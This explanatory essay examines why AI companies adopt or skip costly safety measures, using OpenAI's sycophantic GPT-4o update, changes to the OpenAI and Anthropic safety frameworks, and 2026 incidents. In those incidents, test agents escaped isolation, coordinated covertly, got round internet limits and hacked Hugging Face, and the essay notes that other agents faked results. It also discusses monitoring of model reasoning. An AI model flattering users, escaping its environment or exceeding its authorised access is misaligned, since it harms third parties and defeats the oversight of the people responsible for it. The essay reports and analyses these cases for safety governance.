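AI companies rarely release records detailed enough to show how a rival affected a decision. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several decisions about costly safety measures, including one that OpenAI calls a mistake. These accounts describe what staff knew beforehand, so readers can judge the decisions on that basis rather than by their outcomes. However, the companies wrote the accounts themselves and could have left things out.

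### Why the best choice is hard to identify

The manager in the release example knows that the chance of an accident is 2%, but no AI company has a reliable figure for the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. There have been too few serious accidents to estimate a rate, and many safeguards are so new that nobody knows how well they work.

Informed people also disagree widely about the odds of AI systems taking control from people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicts in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* that companies will impose something like a 10% or 20% chance of this per year. It adds that governments would act much more drastically if they agreed with that estimate.

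More testing does not always show whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

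In the release example, suppose two experts disagree about the chance of an accident, and the check would halve that chance whichever of them is right. One puts it at 0.2%, so the check would save $200,000 on average. The other puts it at 20%, so the check would save $20 million. Since the check costs $1 million, the manager should run it if she thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that the second expert is right. She has no record from which to calculate that chance, and neither does anyone who later criticises her.

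Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to skip a check, because even a small chance that the pessimist is right can justify doing it. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any precaution if the imagined accident were large enough, so a company that can't afford them all needs a way to choose.

### Safety per unit of cost

Redwood Research's essay describes one way a developer might choose safety measures. In the safety-usefulness model, the developer will give up only a limited amount of its AI system's usefulness for safety. It picks the measures that lower risk the most for each unit of usefulness lost and stops when it reaches that limit. Someone who wants the system to be safer can invent measures that reduce usefulness less or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

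Suppose a company faces a 4% chance of a $200 million accident and will spend at most $2 million to lower that chance. It has three possible measures, whose effects add up.

| Measure | Cost | Fall in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| A check before release | $1 million | 1 percentage point |
| Monitoring after release | $1 million | 0.8 points |
| A filter that a regulator wants | $2 million | 0.5 points |

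The company gets the most protection from the check and the monitoring, which together lower the chance by 1.8 points. If it has to satisfy the regulator first, it can afford only the filter, which costs twice what it saves. With a budget of $3 million, it could add the check and lower the chance by 1.5 points in total, still less than the 1.8 points it could have had for $2 million. Halving the filter's cost would also achieve 1.5 points, without a larger budget.

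Redwood Research expects the model to work well in two situations. In the first, the developer worries about safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks a rival a year behind would do great harm if it caught up. In the second, the developer is less worried but makes concessions to people who are, such as valuable employees who might quit. If those employees can choose the concessions, they will ask for whatever gives the most safety for a given cost to the company.

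The model works badly when the people applying pressure have other beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm its staff will adopt whatever calms them with the least effort, even if the staff have barely thought about the risk. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience, and lawmakers tend to require measures that someone can verify. In these cases, whether a measure is easy to explain or has enthusiastic supporters may matter more than how much risk it removes. Redwood Research thinks these cases may be more important than those where the model works well.

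A law could in principle avoid the problem by limiting the total risk and letting the company choose its measures. Redwood Research doubts that this would work in practice, because Redwood would probably distrust a company's estimate that its risk was below the limit.

The essay is an argument about incentives and has no data on what companies have done. If companies follow its model, we should see them keep measures that give a lot of protection for their cost, even when no outsider is asking for them.

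### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes mixed evidence before the launch of a new version of GPT-4o. The model did well on automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test). The users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process.

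The safety measure was to hold back the GPT‑4o update, but OpenAI would then have had to delay several intended improvements, including better use of memory and more recent data. A bad update, by contrast, mainly harmed ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI says it launched the model because users who tried it had responded well, and that this "was the wrong call". Two other explanations are plausible. The testers, like the engineers before Challenger's launch, may have had to prove that something was wrong when they had only an impression. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to favour a version that users enjoyed. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

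Even given what it knew at the time, OpenAI gave the A/B test too much weight. Users may like a model because it is more helpful or because it flatters them, and a good result could not show which. The testers' unease was better evidence. Suppose 10% of updates are harmfully sycophantic and do as well in A/B tests as the rest. A good result then leaves the chance of harmful sycophancy at 10%. If testers are uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, their unease raises the chance to 25%. That would justify a few more days of testing, though perhaps not cancelling the update. OpenAI also had a specific reason to suspect this update, because it had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

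The argument depends on how often testers worry about updates that turn out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year. If testers had worried about most of them and nothing had gone wrong, the decision to launch would look more reasonable.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Being able to withdraw an update quickly makes a launch less risky, although it doesn't help a user who has already acted on bad advice. The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block future launches over bad behaviour that it could not measure precisely, even when A/B tests looked good.

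### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten days before the sycophantic update, OpenAI had revised its safety framework, the published rules for which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

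Staff and competitors could learn from the clause when OpenAI might remove a safeguard, although the clause itself did not remove any. A company that keeps a safeguard its rivals lack may lose time and customers, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose the accident in the release example is a crime committed with the model's help. If nine in ten of the criminals the check stops would use a rival's model instead, the check saves $200,000 instead of $2 million and is no longer worth its cost. But nobody knows how many criminals would switch, and a company that wants to drop a safeguard has a reason to guess high.

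Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the clause appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI may have written the rule to let itself move faster. The timing fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, since companies often revise their rules while they are speeding up for other reasons.

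The clause might also discourage rivals from cutting corners, since it is a mild version of a promise to run a check only while the others do. But if all the other companies adopted it, they could lower their standards almost to the level of the least careful leading developer, though not below it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its own framework more fundamentally in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and a pause in development and deployment if Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models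 and a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals.

The old policy might soon have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next capability levels within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once Anthropic reached those levels. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without something like a pause, potentially for years. A report by the research institute RAND, which Anthropic cites, describes the strictest level of such security as "currently not possible".

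Anthropic would have borne most of the losses from a pause, and it argued that the public might not have benefited, because less careful companies would have continued. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", Futurism reports. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

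Whether Anthropic is right depends on two quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose a pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe from Anthropic's own models by one percentage point. If losing its place among the leading companies raised the chance of a catastrophe from other companies' models by two points, the pause would make everyone less safe. If it raised that chance by only half a point, the pause would be worthwhile on safety grounds. Anthropic has a financial interest in believing the higher figure, though that does not make the figure wrong.

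Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, so the disagreement is about whether those companies could ever agree to pause together. He doesn't think such an agreement is plausible at present.

Karnofsky also argues that the old pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff found that a model had reached the next level, the company might have had to stop work on it, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

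His account of what the policy achieved fits the safety-usefulness model quite well. He says companies should seek the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and he doubts that the old policy always did so. Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how quickly data could leave its computers, to stop people from stealing its models. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, less glamorous security improvements.

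The policy led Anthropic to build strong filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved this level of protection without something very much like the policy, since the work needed cooperation from many busy teams. He is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort. A binding rule may therefore get a company to adopt a measure it would otherwise skip, even if another measure would reduce risk more.

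Critics consider the change a broken promise. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Another says people had made career decisions because of the pledge. A third thinks readers should pay more attention to how much money Anthropic's leaders stand to make. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely also think it broke its commitments.

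The pledge had never been unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that a footnote allowed exceptions. At first the exceptions covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also rewrite the policy whenever it wanted. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it had revised version 3.0 four times by 8 July.

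Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a more favourable view. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest admission to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a public pledge and so would attract less criticism.

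They also name some undemanding commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of capability. If Anthropic wanted to drop only the requirements that no company could meet alone, as it says, it had little reason to leave these out. But it did promise to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards at a similar cost, which a company that simply wanted fewer obligations would not have offered. Most plausibly, Anthropic kept the measures it could manage and stopped promising those it thought it could not, which is close to its own explanation.

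Karnofsky also predicted that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Within six months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both suspended some of their work, but they did so after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Missing safeguards in the tests of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

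The tests were themselves a safety measure, because OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. For the tests, it had switched off the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking, because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task.

This explains only some of the missing safeguards. Monitoring would not have hidden what the models could do, and OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved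 its monitoring after studying the incident.

OpenAI says it now uses significantly more computing power for monitoring. Stricter isolation would have made the tests less convenient, because some tasks required agents to install software. In its technical report, OpenAI says its controls "balanced security and utility" based on how it understood the threat at the time.

OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, where agents were again communicating in a way nobody had intended. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke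 into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

Stopping the test in June would have delayed OpenAI's research, whereas much of the eventual harm fell on another company. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. If so, knowledge was divided among different people, as it was before Challenger's launch. But the staff who investigated the June alert did know about the messages. They may have come to see this behaviour as normal, because agents had been doing similar things for weeks without harming any outsider. They may also have been reluctant to interrupt colleagues' work.

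The staff had good reason to stop the test in June, even though nobody could have known then that the agents would attack Hugging Face. Suppose a day's delay costs $50,000 and an escape that nobody stops costs $10 million on average. Stopping for a day is then worthwhile if the chance of such an escape is above 0.5%. The staff had already linked the alert to agents misusing the company's network, so the chance was probably well above that.

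OpenAI has since adopted a rule that follows this reasoning. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, use software tools during training or testing.

Some useful safeguards might have had smaller drawbacks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task seems impossible. Removing such tasks might also have helped, but it would have made the test less informative about the most capable models.

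Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions, except where noted. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The decisions in May and June matter most for judging whether OpenAI skipped a worthwhile measure, and the main evidence about them is the company's own account. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), even that account shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

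On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and that an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

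A small change to the release example shows why companies might overlook such dangers. Suppose the check itself has a 0.2% chance of causing a $200 million accident, which adds $400,000 to its expected cost. The check is still worth running, but spending another $100,000 on better isolation would lower that chance to 0.02% and cut the expected cost of an accident by $360,000. A manager who thinks of the check as the safety measure may not ask whether it needs safeguards of its own.

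### Pauses and a shelved release

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In this stage of training, models attempt tasks and learn from their scores. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and moved staff to security work. OpenAI says these measures came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

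OpenAI did pause for two weeks, but it also had selfish reasons to do so. The agents had gained full control of one of its own research clusters, so it would have needed better security even if it didn't care about Hugging Face. It also had a reputation to repair. The pause is therefore not clear evidence that OpenAI would do the same if only outsiders were at risk.

OpenAI's safety framework may also have played a part. The company says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of what Astra, its next model, might be able to do. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for models at the highest capability level during development as well as after release. If that rule influenced the two-week pause, Karnofsky was too pessimistic about such policies, although a pause that short may not be the significant slowdown he had in mind.

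OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said an agent in a training run had got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

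Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company that shelves a finished model loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI may have been protecting the public, or it may have expected another incident to harm it more than the delay would. The decision fits either motive, since a model that ignores its limits is also a bad product.

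Anthropic's response was also expensive. The company reported on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. If each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, that is more than $6 million a month, not counting the products they would otherwise have built. Suspending the tests also had a downside for safety, because Anthropic learned less about its models in the meantime.

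### Did the measures follow incidents?

Most of these measures came after something had visibly gone wrong.

| Measure | What came shortly before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, May 2025 | Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low |
| OpenAI's tests for sycophancy, 2025 | A faulty update reached the public |
| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and Astra was approaching |
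| Anthropic's suspended tests and training, 2026 | Models entered real systems without permission |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | An agent got around limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Internal tests went badly, after months of incidents |

The first case is the clearest exception, because Anthropic introduced those safeguards before any public disaster. Its policy required them once the company could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic says their cost was reasonable, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do if a precaution were ruinously expensive. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception. OpenAI acted on its own tests, but the company might have judged the results more leniently in a quieter year.

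The list probably exaggerates how often companies wait for an incident before acting. A company has to explain itself after a public failure, but it can delay a model for a month without telling anyone. Six well-known cases are also too few to estimate how often AI companies skip worthwhile measures.

Acting only after an incident can be sensible. Suppose the manager with two expert estimates of the accident risk, 0.2% and 20%, gives the higher one only a 3% chance of being right. The check is then worth about $794,000 to her, so she reasonably skips it. If an accident follows, the chance that the higher estimate is right rises to 76%, and the check becomes worth about $15 million. She now has good reason to adopt it, but her earlier decision may still have been correct given what she knew.

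But she could have learned as much from a harmless escape, if harmless escapes are also 100 times as likely when the higher estimate is right. There are many lesser incidents to learn from. METR has documented 44 in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack says the attack might be the last major warning before something worse. OpenAI had a chance to learn from a harmless escape in late May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

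## What makes decision-makers take the costly measure?

A company can learn from a near miss only if someone reports it and a manager accepts the delay that follows. What would persuade the manager depends on why she hesitates. Better figures won't change her mind if she is protecting her job, and a forgiving employer won't help if she is worried about losing customers to a rival.

### Judging how a manager decided

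An employer could judge a frightened manager by how she makes a decision, which she controls, rather than by the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) contrasts these two kinds of accountability.

Rewarding justified checks can cost far less than rewarding the avoidance of accidents. Suppose again that running the check adds half a percentage point to the manager's risk of dismissal, and that her job is worth $2 million to her. Running the check then costs her an expected $10,000. A bonus slightly above $10,000 for each check that the evidence justified would change her choice. A bonus for avoiding accidents would have to exceed $1 million per release, because the check raises her chance of earning it by only one percentage point. But the cheaper bonus works only if somebody reads her reasoning and can tell whether it is sound, because otherwise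 she will run useless checks too.

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that having to justify a decision improves people's thinking only under certain conditions. People need to know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain their decision. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and about how they decided, and have views that they cannot guess. The last condition is not met when a manager answers to a boss who she knows wants the model out on Friday.

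*Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, and it did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information.

Judging people on their process also helps less when the problem is complicated. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which this kind of accountability consistently improved judgement on relatively simple tasks, where each clue counts separately. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. The decisions at the Macondo well were closer to the complicated kind, since each weak safeguard mattered mainly because others were weak too.

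It can be worth assessing decision-makers on their results as well as on how they decide. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a 2017 study of forecasters, those held accountable for both process and results were more accurate than those held accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those held accountable only for results. But forecasters soon find out whether they were right. An employer can learn almost nothing from a manager's accident record about whether she was right to use or skip a check against rare accidents, so the employer has little to judge her by except how she decided.

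### Making it safe to report and to object

Decision-makers in aviation can get more information without waiting for accidents. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots and others in the industry, and it removes names before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

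In the release example, suppose harmless near misses are ten times as common as accidents and the check halves both. Near misses then follow 20% of unchecked releases and 10% of checked ones. An analyst would need about 200 releases of each kind to detect the difference by counting near misses, but about 2,300 of each by counting only accidents. Several companies could together collect data on 200 of each, but only if their staff reported most near misses.

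Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have improved too, so the trend cannot show how much the reports contributed. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because it rises when people become more willing to report. The protection covers a pilot who admits a mistake, but not a manager who orders an expensive delay.

A decision-maker's own workplace may matter more to her. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 315 managers in a large organisation. It examined whether psychological safety and "authentic" leadership, meaning that the leader is honest, fair and consistent, could protect against defensive decisions. Managers read realistic scenarios and rated how likely they were to choose options that served either themselves or the organisation.

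*Fending for Yourself in the Workplace*, a summary of the experiment by Tran, Nandula and colleagues, reports that neither protection made a significant difference overall, but that the effect of one depended on the other. Around 18% of managers made the most defensive choices when they had neither protection, compared with 12% when they lacked psychological safety but had an authentic leader. If managers already felt safe, the leader's authenticity made no further difference, so one good protection may be enough.

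Tran and colleagues question whether the study shows cause and effect, because its hypotheses seem to describe correlations. The experiment is stronger evidence of cause than the earlier survey of 950 managers, but it measured choices in hypothetical scenarios, where managers may be braver than in a real meeting with their boss.

Artinger and colleagues also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities. The managers had said that about 20% of their own most important decisions were defensive, and about 34% of their colleagues'. They valued a defensive choice at about 70% of the best option. If 34% of decisions lose 30% of their value, the loss is 10.2%, close to the published figure. Using the 20% that managers reported for themselves, the loss is only 6%. Both calculations assume that a loss of value in important decisions causes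 the same percentage loss of revenue, which is doubtful in a public administration. Artinger and colleagues call their figure a "first estimate". Even if it is right, it doesn't measure how much the organisation would save with better leadership.

### Making the company pay for accidents

A brave manager may still work for a company that has no financial reason to run the check. The check costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so the company gains from it only if the company itself would lose more than $100 million in an accident.

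| The company's position | Exposure | Saving from the $1 million check |
|---|---|---|
| It must pay the full $200 million and can afford to | $200 million | $2 million |
| It must pay in full but has only $50 million | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| It can afford to pay, but victims have a 40% chance of proving their case | $80 million on average | $0.8 million |
| The law limits its liability to $75 million | $75 million | $0.75 million |

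Only the company in the top row would run the check to save money. A stricter liability law would help in the bottom two rows, but it cannot make a company pay money it doesn't have. The threshold also rises with the cost of the measure. For a $1 billion measure that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a company's exposure would have to be above $1 trillion.

Compulsory insurance can give a company a reason to run the check even if it is too small to pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose the company with $50 million must buy insurance for the other $150 million. The insurer expects to pay out $3 million per release without the check and $1.5 million with it. If it lowers the premium to match, the company saves $1.5 million on insurance and $0.5 million on its own losses, so it runs the check. If the insurer cannot tell whether the company ran the check, it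 charges the same either way, and the company saves only the $0.5 million. The insurer also has to estimate the risk, which nobody can yet do with confidence for an AI catastrophe.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that an American law of 1957 limits liability for a nuclear accident to the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can collect quickly, but a large enough accident would cost more than the insurance fund could pay. The paper suggests offering AI companies a similar limit if they pass a certification of their safety practices. A company might accept certification to get the limit, but the limit would also reduce its financial reason to take safety measures that the certifier doesn't check.

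In research on nuclear operators, judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of safety decisions can reduce an operator's legal exposure and make insurance easier to get. This is good evidence of what these professionals look for, but it doesn't show whether the operators who kept such records had fewer accidents.

Kierans and colleagues go further and claim that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what care was reasonable. They rely on a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. Most tugs had none, but Hand, the judge in the barge case, wrote for the court that common practice was no defence when a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could save. A similar ruling would have made Merenstein's position much stronger, since the patient's lawyer relied on what most doctors did.

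The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. Its suggested actions include making a plan to halt an AI system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues argue that a company without such a plan may already be failing in its legal duty.

This is a reasonable prediction about how courts might rule, but Kierans and colleagues cite no court that has ruled this way about AI. The agency itself tells companies to use the guidance as best suits their needs, and a defendant could cite that in reply. The victim would also have to show that the missing plan caused the harm. That is difficult even in hospitals, where a court may be unable to tell a doctor's mistake from a fault in the software.

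A lawsuit against OpenAI may test some of these questions. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He accused it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has the same problem and that the suit singles it out.

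California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from OpenAI (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. It would take 40,000 violations to reach $100 million. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI far more, because it also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). The accusations are not yet proven, and a suit filed four months after the attack cannot show how the threat of liability affected decisions made before the attack.

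### Rules for every company, and promises by one

A rule that makes every company run the check removes the cost of falling behind a rival, because no company delays alone. A secure job or full liability doesn't remove that cost. In the two-firm race, each firm would be $1 million better off under the rule than if both skipped the check.

The rule needs a penalty, since a firm in that race gains $1 million by skipping the check whatever its rival does. If regulators catch 20% of firms that skip it, the fine has to exceed $5 million. The rule also has to apply to the relevant rivals, because if a foreign competitor can ignore it and take the lead during the delay, the firm still loses more than the check saves. So far, the evidence for common rules in AI comes from models and experiments, not from comparisons of regulated and unregulated developers.

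According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026), on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules and cited their own decisions to pause testing and releases.

Without a common rule, a company can still commit in advance to a safety measure, before it knows how tempting it will be to skip it. The commitment can also protect the manager, who no longer has to defend a delay that company policy requires.

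An advance commitment works only if the decision-maker would lose more than it gains by breaking it. If a firm in the two-firm race has promised its customers that it will run the check, and breaking the promise would lose it $3 million of business, it will keep the promise, because skipping the check gains only $1 million. But if it can rewrite the promise before the release and lose only $500,000, it will do so and skip the check. Whether or not Anthropic had good reasons for removing its pledge to pause, the removal shows that a company can change even a prominent commitment.

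A company could make its promise harder to rewrite by requiring an outsider's consent, or by letting changes take effect only after a year. It would then have to run its next check. But if the promise turned out to be a mistake, the company would be stuck with it for a year.

Whoever makes a promise usually also decides whether its conditions apply. Anthropic's safety framework, for example, sets thresholds for how much its models speed up AI research. METR examined the company's August risk report with access to private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, later wrote that the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" also appeared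 to have been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

METR's disagreement is evidence that outside reviewers with access to private data can reach a different conclusion from the company's and publish it. The evidence for outside review would be stronger if Anthropic then took an expensive measure it would not otherwise have taken. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of where it stands against the framework, along with new safety and security steps, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

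### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Such evaluators could address several causes of skipped measures. They can gather facts scattered across teams, give worried employees someone to talk to, and tell customers and rivals whether a company ran its checks.

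Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The clearest published terms are those for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports METR's terms, while thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) report Apollo's.

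| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, records and approved staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

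If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with the employee. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms make it harder for employees to pass on concerns that their managers would rather keep quiet.

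Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators until the company fired him, said Altman's promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Thezvi thinks the programme plausibly meets what OpenAI agreed with the White House but falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI had never defined "employee-like access", so it did not need to rewrite the promise.

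Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the original idea, but both companies choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes for more work from a company has a career concern of its own. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. It also works with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators.

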